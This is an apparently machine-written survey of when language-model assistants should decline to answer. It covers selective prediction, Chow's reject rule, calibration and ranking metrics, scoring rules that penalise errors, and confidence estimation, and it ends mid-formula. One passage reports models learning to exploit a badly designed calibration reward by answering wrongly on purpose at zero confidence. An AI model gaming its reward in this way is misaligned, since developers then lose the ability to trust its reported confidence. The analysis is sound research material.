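# When a General-Purpose AI Assistant Should Decline to Answer: Abstention and Selective Prediction Across Mixed Tasks

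## What declining to answer means and how it is measured

In machine learning, abstention means declining to give a definite answer, either because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no definite answer. Decades before chatbots, engineers built a "reject option" into programs that classified images or signals, so that doubtful cases went to a person or to a slower, more careful procedure instead of being mislabeled. Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have revived interest in abstention because they write false statements as fluently as true ones.

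A general-purpose assistant has a harder problem than a classifier with one task. The same person may ask it to edit an email, find a bug in a script and name the deputy mayor of a small town in 1911. It will nearly always edit the email well, usually find the bug, and probably fail to name the deputy mayor. Selective prediction, which means answering only some inputs so that the remaining answers are more reliable, could help. How much it helps depends on whether anyone can identify bad answers in advance, and on how many good answers are withheld with them.

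### Three reasons to decline

In the deputy mayor example, the model does not know the answer, but somebody could look it up and a better model might get it right. Other questions have no determinate answer as asked. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large test of whether models decline when they should, includes the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has not mentioned, so veterinary knowledge alone cannot determine it. An assistant also declines some requests because answering them would do harm.

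The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats all three as abstention. It describes a system that checks whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident enough, and whether the query and answer fit human values. The system declines outright if any check fails completely. This is a sensible way to design a product, but a measure of reliability should separate declining because an answer may be wrong from declining because it may be harmful. A model should refuse to give the recipe for a nerve agent even if it has the recipe exactly right, so the probability of being correct is irrelevant to that decision. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals based on policy, safety or copyright. Most work on selective prediction studies abstention in this narrower sense, and harmful requests need separate treatment.

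The line between not knowing and having no answer is blurrier. Kirichenko and colleagues sort their questions into six kinds:

- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer;
- questions built on a false premise;
- questions about events too recent for the model's training data;
- questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, like the dog's weight;
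- questions that leave the asker's intention unclear.

Questions about recent events have answers that the model had no chance to learn, so they could just as well count as cases of ignorance. The distinction between ignorance and defective questions still matters in practice, because confidence scores are better at detecting ignorance. Wen and colleagues observe that answerability is difficult to express in terms of model confidence. In the dog example, a model can assume a weight of 10 kg, multiply correctly, and have good reason to be confident in the product.

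"I don't know" counts as declining, but it is also somewhat unclear which other replies do. Wen and colleagues class a reply such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be..." as partial abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response as abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable, even when it answers part of it. They used a small language model to apply this definition to tens of thousands of responses, and it was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. Small differences between published abstention rates are therefore somewhat unreliable.

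### Counting answers and errors

Suppose an assistant receives the following mix of 1,000 prompts, each with a right answer that someone could check.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| Mathematics or coding | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| Obscure facts | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 840 | 160 | 84% |

If the assistant answers all 1,000 prompts, it gets 160 wrong, a base error rate of 16%. If it declines every prompt about an obscure fact, its answer rate, the share of prompts it answers, falls to 90%. Its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is then 90 out of 900, or 10%.

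This is an improvement, but it has two drawbacks. The assistant has withheld 30 answers that would have been correct, which is known as over-abstention. The 10% error rate is also an average that hardly any user experiences. Someone who uses the assistant for everyday tasks sees errors 5% of the time, while a programmer still sees them 20% of the time.

Risk and answer rate have to be reported together, because either one alone is easy to improve without any skill at choosing what to decline. If an assistant declined 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random, it would produce about 144 wrong answers instead of 160. Wrong answers per prompt received would fall, but the risk among the answers given would still be 16%. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same problem with two imaginary models. The first answers 5% of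 questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it gives correct answers to just under 5%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing what to decline, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison holds the answer rate fixed, which seems right.

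A model's answer rate is weak evidence that it chooses well when to answer, even when the rate matches the share of problems it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to say, before attempting a problem, whether they would solve it themselves or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a small model chose to attempt 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8% of them by the paper's test. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct decision, reached 87.8%.

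Most selective-prediction papers call the answer rate "coverage", but the word means something else in conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that output a set of candidate answers. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines coverage as the probability that the set contains the truth, on average over all cases. A selective predictor with 90% coverage answers nine prompts in ten and may be wrong on many of them, whereas a conformal predictor with the same coverage may return a set for every prompt, and that set contains the truth nine times in ten but may be too large to be useful.

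### Calibration and ranking ability

To decline the right prompts, a system needs a confidence score, which is any number that tends to be higher when the answer is correct. The score can come from the model's word probabilities, its stated confidence or a separate program. It can be good in two ways that people often confuse.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each confidence bin, averaged across bins and weighted by bin size. Ranking ability is how reliably right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know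 but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often that bet wins, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A confidence score can rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose five of ten answers are right, and the score is 95% for each right answer and 90% for each wrong one. The AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 92% would let through every correct answer and withhold every error. But none of the answers scored at 90% are right, and the calibration error is 0.475. A user who asked only for answers at least 80% likely to be correct would receive all ten. A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold, as it would be here if all ten answers were scored at 50%.

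Real models show milder versions of this. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports both measures for a Llama model before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common form of training that rewards answers an automatic check marks as correct. Averaged over four datasets, AUROC rose from 0.747 to 0.767 and calibration error rose from 0.173 to 0.186. The ranking therefore got slightly better while the probabilities got slightly worse, though the shifts are small and may not matter much for this one model.

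Papers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) objects to AUROC because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same score, which makes the measure less useful for deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC because models' self-reported confidence is so often on the wrong scale that a measure that ignores scale gives a fairer picture of the information in it. Which matters more depends largely on how the threshold is set. A developer who picks it by trying out values on graded examples needs only a good ranking, since this process corrects for inflated confidences. If the threshold is a stated probability, as when a user says "answer only if you are 80% sure", the model's confidence has to match how often it is right.

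Recalibration cannot repair a bad ranking. The standard methods change the confidence scores but keep the answers in the same order, so at any given answer rate the system declines the same prompts as before. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) derives this formally and confirms it in experiments with image and language models. In the experiments, selection improved with scores that could reorder the predictions.

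The 1,000 prompts show how both measures can make a score look better than it is. Suppose the score depends only on the kind of task, so it is always 95%, 80% or 30%. It is perfectly calibrated by construction, and its AUROC over all prompts is about 0.80, counting ties as half a win. But among the 300 mathematics and coding prompts, it is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, because all 300 have the same score.

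### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) settled the basic case of when a pattern-recognition system should answer, given a trustworthy probability p that its answer is correct. If a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has penalty w, and declining has penalty d, then the expected penalty for answering is (1 − p) × w. This is lower than d exactly when p is greater than the threshold t = 1 − d/w. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as declining, t is 0.75; if it is ten times as bad, t is 0.9.

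In the invented example, if an error carries four times the penalty of declining, answering everything gives a total penalty of 640 units (160 errors at 4 each). Declining the obscure facts gives 460, and declining mathematics and coding as well gives 520. The lowest total therefore comes from following the rule, which is to decline only tasks where accuracy is below 75%. At ten to one, the same policies give 1,600, 1,000 and 700, so the assistant should answer only everyday tasks, even though the model's accuracy has not changed.

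The rule is optimal under two conditions, both of which are hard for a general-purpose assistant to meet. The first is that someone can state the costs. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that people can do this in many applications, and give the example of putting a cost on an autopilot handing control back to the driver. The costs of a chatbot's errors also vary from prompt to prompt, since a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film title. The rule can accommodate varying costs. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost of rejecting differs between inputs and the threshold changes with it. But someone must still supply the cost for each input, and an assistant usually has little idea what its user will do with the answer.

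The other condition is that the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) examines what happens when they are not. If a classifier's estimates run too high for one class and too low for another, a single threshold accepts doubtful cases in the first class and rejects sound ones in the second. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas separate thresholds for the two classes can correct both. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto tested this by classifying pixels from aerial and radar-type imagery of English farmland into five types of land use. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy at every rejection rate they tried, but this evidence is less convincing than their argument because they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels on which they reported the results, which favours the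 method with more thresholds to tune. The argument still carries over to an assistant if tasks take the place of classes. No single threshold is correct for a model whose confidence estimates are too high on obscure facts and too low on arithmetic.

### The risk-coverage curve

Because it is hard to weigh wrong answers against declined ones, much of the field avoids choosing a threshold and instead plots risk against answer rate for every possible one. This plot is called the risk-coverage curve. Lowering the threshold makes the system answer more prompts, usually with a higher error rate, and raising it does the reverse. With the score that recognises only the task, the invented assistant has three options: answer everything at 16% risk, 90% at 10%, or 60% at 5%.

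El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied this trade-off directly. At one end of their curve, the system answers everything with the lowest error it can reach. At the other, it must never err, and the aim is to answer as much as possible. They assumed an idealised setting in which the learner's candidate rules include a perfect one. With a finite number of candidates, a learner that has seen enough examples can guarantee zero errors and still answer nearly everything. With infinitely many, this can be impossible. Even for simple linear classifiers, some data distributions require the learner to decline every input to be certain of never erring. Language models are far from this setting, but the result is a reason not to assume that a little abstention can always eliminate errors.

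Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the curve to deep neural networks. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, was about 93.5% accurate when it labelled every test image. When it declined about 7% of them, its error rate on the rest was 3.8%, and when it declined 21%, the error rate fell to 0.9%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they compared two confidence scores at an answer rate of 60%. The error rate was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other. These results are for one kind of task, and the networks had two advantages that an assistant lacks: a fixed list of labels, and test images from the same source as the images used to set the threshold.

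Rabanser and Papernot compare real systems with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one, which gives the best possible curve. A model with 84% accuracy could then answer 84% of prompts without error. If it answered 900 of 1,000 prompts, 60 answers would be wrong, for a risk of 6.7%, compared with 10% when it declines all the obscure facts. The 3.3-point difference arises because declining by task ignores differences between individual prompts. A real system is unlikely to close such a gap completely, because the ideal requires every error to be foreseeable, and some prompts are so ambiguous that getting the answer right is partly luck.

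The curve and Chow's rule are closely related. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways to state the problem: set a penalty for declining, fix the highest acceptable risk and answer as much as possible, or fix the lowest acceptable answer rate and minimise the risk. It proves that the best policy has the same form in each case. The policy accepts cases whose probability of error is below a cut-off, rejects those above it, and, if necessary, makes a weighted random choice for those exactly at it. In the invented example, a 10% ceiling on risk, a 90% floor on the answer rate, and a judgement that one error is as bad as three declined answers all lead to declining only the obscure facts. A developer who asks for "at most 10% errors" has therefore also set how bad an error is relative to a declined answer, perhaps without noticing.

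There are five competing views on how to choose a point on the curve. The first is to tell the model how bad an error is and let it decide whether to answer. The second is to leave that decision to a threshold outside the model. Some statisticians want a guarantee for that threshold, based on graded examples, and others want separate thresholds for different groups, updated as conditions change. The fifth view is that an assistant should hedge, ask the user a question or look the answer up before it declines. Their proponents disagree about whether confidence means the same thing on every task, whether real users resemble the sample used to set the threshold, whether models decline on the right questions, and who is harmed when the assistant doesn't answer.

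## First view: tell the model what an error costs and let it decide

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, of OpenAI and Georgia Tech, made the best-known case for the first view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which they revised for Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinating", largely because developers compare them on tests that reward guessing. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question and scoring the response accordingly. The model can then decide, for each question, whether its answer is good enough to give.

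### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know", so even a perfectly calibrated model maximizes its expected score by answering every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the argument, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while declining has none.

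Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science to software repair, and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it fails to help, while a fair answer containing factual errors could score 5 or 6.

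Two OpenAI models show how this distorts comparisons. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed it to test whether models "know what they know". In a run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins, despite making nearly four times as many errors. (GPT-5-mini is hardly a model of reliability either, since more than half of the answers it did give were wrong.)

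The argument about what these scores reward is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much hallucination it explains. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowers its scores on accuracy leaderboards, so a developer can evidently resist the pressure to guess.

### Facts that appear once

Scoring may explain why models still guess after later training, but the guessing starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that we should expect some falsehoods from this stage even if every sentence in the training text is true.

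Their proof compares writing statements with the easier job of sorting them into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can sort statements by labelling as valid those to which it gives a probability above some cut-off. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus some correction terms. Correct spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort spellings well and seldom misspells. No pattern distinguishes a stranger's real birthday from the 364 other dates, so a model that has never seen the birthday can't sort statements about it and will produce false ones.

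For facts with no pattern, one can estimate the theorem's minimum error rate by counting how many appear only once. Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. Pretrained models should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimator that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the animals in a catch belong to species caught only once, then about a fifth of the next catch will probably belong to species nobody has caught yet. Similarly, the model may have memorised the facts that appear once, but their number indicates how many similar facts never appeared at all.

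With probability at least 99%, the exact bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, E = 364 and a billion examples, the two middle terms come to about 0.01, which leaves 0.19 − δ. With only a million examples they come to about 0.12, and the bound is much weaker.

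The bound depends heavily on δ, which measures how far the model's output differs from real text in the share of statements above the probability cut-off. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, different from the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but its output would look nothing like its training text, so δ would be large and the bound would allow zero errors. The theorem therefore applies to models that imitate text faithfully, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, as OpenAI also stresses.

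Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem either. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows why with a model that remembers every fact it has seen. On unseen facts, it declines exactly as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated in the theorem's sense, but its error rate is still close to the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. An earlier version of the theorem, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not cover prompts or abstention.

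The result helps explain why a general assistant is so much worse at recalling obscure facts than at editing emails. It doesn't explain other errors, such as the book and article references that models are notorious for inventing, because most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

### The open rubric

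An open rubric is a test question that includes the scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − L(1 − p). This is positive exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L), the threshold t.

The question can state the same stakes as a reward. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and declining earns t, then answering is worth p and declining is worth t, so the model should again answer when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this version into the first. An error penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to 75% credit for declining. (The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

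This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L, so L = 3 makes an error four times as bad as declining. The table applies four penalties to the 1,000 invented prompts from the previous section, assuming the assistant answers all of them.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Everyday tasks | Mathematics or coding | Obscure facts | Total |
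|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 570 | 240 | 30 | 840 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 540 | 180 | −40 | 680 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 480 | 60 | −180 | 360 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 300 | −300 | −600 | −600 |

Setting L = 3 gives the four-to-one case again, where the best policy is to decline only the questions about obscure facts. This raises the total from 360 to 540, or from 840 to 885 if declining earns 0.75 instead.

A model that judges each question separately could do better. Suppose it picks out 25 of the 100 obscure facts as ones it is likely to get right, and it gets 24 of them right. Answering only those gains 24 points and loses 3, for a total of 561. Leaving the decision to the model is attractive because it may have information about a particular question that no rule about types of task can use. But this works only if the model's estimates of its chances are roughly right. If it estimated that every obscure answer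 was 80% likely to be correct, it would answer all 100 and lose 180 points.

Exams have long used negative marking, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the model should be told the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model may score higher at some settings and a bold one at others, and developers can't know in advance which setting the examiner will choose. If the question states the threshold, the best behaviour at every setting is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds it. The choice of threshold then matters much less, and it could even be random.

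They also want open rubrics in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test. Some public scoreboards now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes an index of factual reliability. A model scores zero on it by giving as many right answers as wrong ones, which corresponds to L = 1. Only four of 40 models scored above zero when the index launched, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

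### Four models on SimpleQA

For their case study, Kalai and colleagues asked whether a developer who cared only about scores would adopt a simple safeguard against hallucination. With it, the model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer, and if not, it declines. The team ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without this check. They asked each question once with no scoring rule, and then with a rule that offered a reward of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 for declining.

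The table gives the average score per question for the two lowest penalties. The L = 0 columns are plain accuracy.

| Model | L = 0, no rule stated | L = 1, no rule stated | L = 0, rule stated | L = 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
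| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the share of questions answered wrongly. Without a stated rule, the check reduced Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but also lowered its accuracy by ten percentage points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, and its accuracy fell by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, which is the perverse incentive the paper describes.

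With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Declining has no benefit at L = 0, so at that setting the model used a different prompt to pick the better of its two answers. The gain of one or two points there comes from having a second attempt, not from abstention.

All four models declined more often as the threshold rose. At L = 1, stating the rule alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But the check, a fixed procedure that compares two answers, did at least about as well as stating the rule. GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the check alone. Gemini also did better with the check, and the two approaches roughly tied for the other two models.

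The results at higher penalties are worse for the first view. At L = 3 and L = 9, every model scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by replying "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A score below zero at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although it had in effect been told to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues present this as a strength of open rubrics, which expose overconfidence that ordinary accuracy scores hide. The rubric does work as a test in that way, but stating the penalty was clearly not enough to make these models abstain when they should have on these questions.

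The study is narrow. SimpleQA consists entirely of short factual questions, many of them obscure, so it resembles the assistant's worst 100 prompts much more than its other 900. The team used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table does not reliably show which company's model is best. All four models also date from 2025.

### Training the incentive into the model

Stating the stakes helps only if the model can act on them, and several groups have tried to train that ability. R-Tuning, an early method from 2023, checked which training questions a model already answered correctly, then fine-tuned it to say it was sure after those answers and unsure after the others. The method could not account for how serious an error would be.

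In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, and training makes the behaviour that earns more reward more common. TruthRL, a method from 2025, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the open rubric with L, the penalty for a wrong answer, fixed at 1. Ideally, the trained model would therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whether the question is about a film title or a drug dose. Models trained to abstain also tend to settle at one answer rate, which is a large part of the case for the second view.

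The obvious improvement is to vary the penalty during training and tell the model what it is. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on a four-billion-parameter model in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. For each mathematics problem, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for an error at t/(1 − t). In preliminary runs, the model largely ignored t and declined too often even at t = 0, where declining can never help. They attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. The size of the penalties may also matter, since the penalty is 1 at t = 0.5 but 99 at t = 0.99, and it grows without limit as t approaches 1. This was one small model in a short run, so a better-designed attempt might succeed.

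Their second design worked much better. The model gives an answer along with a confidence c, and a program declines on its behalf whenever c is below t. The reward is the average result over all values of t, after rescaling so that no single result is worse than −1. This comes to 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.09 for reporting 30% and −0.27 for reporting 90%. Statisticians call a reward that makes honest reporting the best policy a proper scoring rule.

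Wu and colleagues tested the trained model on 100 very hard mathematics problems. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.786 for the same model trained only to be correct. Training it to report confidence honestly did not reduce its accuracy, which was 39.5%, compared with 36.1% for the other version. GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems but had an AUROC of only 0.706. This comparison favors the small model, which had trained on mathematics with this reward, while GPT-5 was only prompted for its confidence. Some of the improvement carried over to factual questions, though unevenly.

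*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how proper scoring rules can go wrong when designers add them to a reward carelessly. Suppose the reward depends only on calibration and deducts the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A model with an even chance of being right loses 0.25 on average if it reports 50% confidence. It loses nothing if it writes deliberate nonsense and reports zero confidence, so the reward encourages answers that are sure to be wrong.

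Adding one point for each right answer removes the incentive to fail deliberately, as long as the deduction isn't too large. Damani and colleagues proposed this combination, which is algebraically the same as Wu and colleagues' reward. But if the designer doubles the deduction, the incentive returns for hard questions. A real attempt with a 25% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.125, while deliberate failure at zero confidence still earns 0. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such rewards on realistic training data. They also proved that averaging the open rubric's penalties over thresholds never creates this incentive, whatever weight each threshold gets. A designer who expects high stakes can therefore give more weight to high thresholds without encouraging deliberate failure.

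In one sense, this success counts against the first view, because the model no longer decides whether to answer. It only reports a number, and a separate program applies the threshold. In the design that failed, the model knew the threshold and made the decision itself.

### When nobody states the stakes

The main objection to using open rubrics to guide assistants, as with Chow's rule, is that someone has to specify how bad an error would be, and users rarely do. A user who asks about a drug dose might want a 99% confidence threshold, and one who asks for a film title might accept 50%, but neither will mention a number, and many users wouldn't know which to give.

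Kalai and colleagues concede that, for this reason, tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error, though assigning penalties to different harms is difficult. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but a ranking alone is not enough to fix a threshold. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says the target could change with the context but doesn't explain how the model would work it out.

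Their better reply is that open rubrics are mainly for tests. People guess in exams because they know they are being tested, and are more careful elsewhere. If a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers includes an instruction to guess, a developer can make a model cautious by default without losing points. GPT-5-mini behaves somewhat like this. With no rule stated, it declined 63.2% of SimpleQA questions, but when told that only right answers counted, it declined 1.5%. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above the 20.2% that o4-mini scored under the same instruction. Only around 9% of the extra answers were right, so the answers it had withheld by default were mostly wrong.

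This convincingly answers the complaint that caution ruins test scores, but it doesn't settle how cautious the default should be. Kalai and colleagues allow for a threshold in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives an assistant. That may be enough for a tool with one purpose. A hospital could set a high threshold for a program that only answers questions about doses. The developer of a general assistant would have to choose one threshold for both the dose and the film title, or rely on the model to estimate how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is.

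## Second view: decide outside the model with a confidence threshold

With the confidence report that worked for Wu and colleagues, a separate program made the final decision instead of the model. The second view relies entirely on this separation. The model answers every question, a separate calculation gives each answer a confidence score, and the assistant shows the answer only if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this selective answering.

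The main advantage of this approach is that a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model. A hospital could set it at 0.95 for questions about doses, while a film quiz could use the same model with a threshold of 0.5. The confidence score is also separate from the model, so a developer can switch to a better score without changing the model. The approach also doesn't rely on the model to act sensibly when told the stakes. As under the first view, though, someone still has to choose the threshold.

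### Where the score comes from

The score that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model already produces. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The score is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities over the answer. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the average is −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. But this score measures confidence in the wording as well as in the fact. It can also mislead when a model reasons before answering, because once its reasoning has led to the wrong name, the model may give that name a probability near 1.

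To compute a score known as P(True), a program gives the model the question and its own proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and compares the probabilities that the next word is "True" or "False". If "True" is three times as likely, the score is 0.75. This takes one more short pass through the model.

A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This takes a few extra tokens and works even when the company that runs the model hides its token probabilities. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) tested both token probability and stated confidence with four models on nine datasets, three of which mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Depending on the model, 48% to 61% of the resulting decisions to answer or decline were right.

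Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and check whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with two answers, the minimum. With more samples, a program has to work out which answers count as the same. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together if each implies the other, then measure how spread out the answers are across the groups. Their measure, semantic entropy, is the sum of −p ln p over all groups, where p is the share of samples in a group. It is zero when every sample means the same thing.

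Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy by exact wording | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 |
| Deputy mayor in 1911 | One name (5), a second name (3), a third name (2) | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Counting exact wordings makes the model look slightly less certain about Paris than about the deputy mayor, so a threshold on that score would wrongly withhold the Paris answer first. Grouping answers by meaning corrects the order, and any threshold between 0 and 1.03 would then keep the Paris answer and withhold the one about the deputy mayor.

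Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The method is designed to catch confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. A model that learned a common misconception will repeat it every time, so its semantic entropy will be zero and the method will miss the error. The grouping can also overstate uncertainty. When asked when a satellite television service launched, one model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and the method treated this as uncertainty.

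The remaining kind of score comes from inside the model. As it processes text, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on answers graded right or wrong to predict correctness from the hidden state at the end of an answer. Once trained, it takes very little computation to run, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies often don't provide to outsiders. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, with no further sampling when the assistant is in use.

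Confidence is a poor guide for defective questions like the one about the dog's dose, so Gourabathina and colleagues propose a different outside check. They have the model reconstruct, from its own written reasoning, the question that the reasoning seems to answer, and they compare this with what the user asked. If the reasoning assumes a weight of 10 kg, the reconstructed question should be about a 10 kg dog. The user gave no weight, and the mismatch is a sign that the assistant should decline. With this check, 70% to 76% of decisions were correct, depending on the model, and it beat five other methods in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. It also generally helped on the datasets where every question has an answer, though it is less obvious why it should catch a wrong name for the deputy mayor, since the reconstructed question would presumably match the user's.

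### Choosing better or answering better

Training a model to abstain might still be worth the loss of control if it made the model better at choosing what to decline. Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. Because a trained model has a single answer rate, they adjusted the external threshold, which can produce any answer rate, until both systems answered the same number of questions, and then compared their error rates.

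At the same answer rate, and starting from the same model, one system can beat another in only two ways. It can get more of its answers right, which they call answering ability, or it can withhold more of the answers that would have been wrong, which they call distinguishing ability. The exact relationship is

risk = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c,

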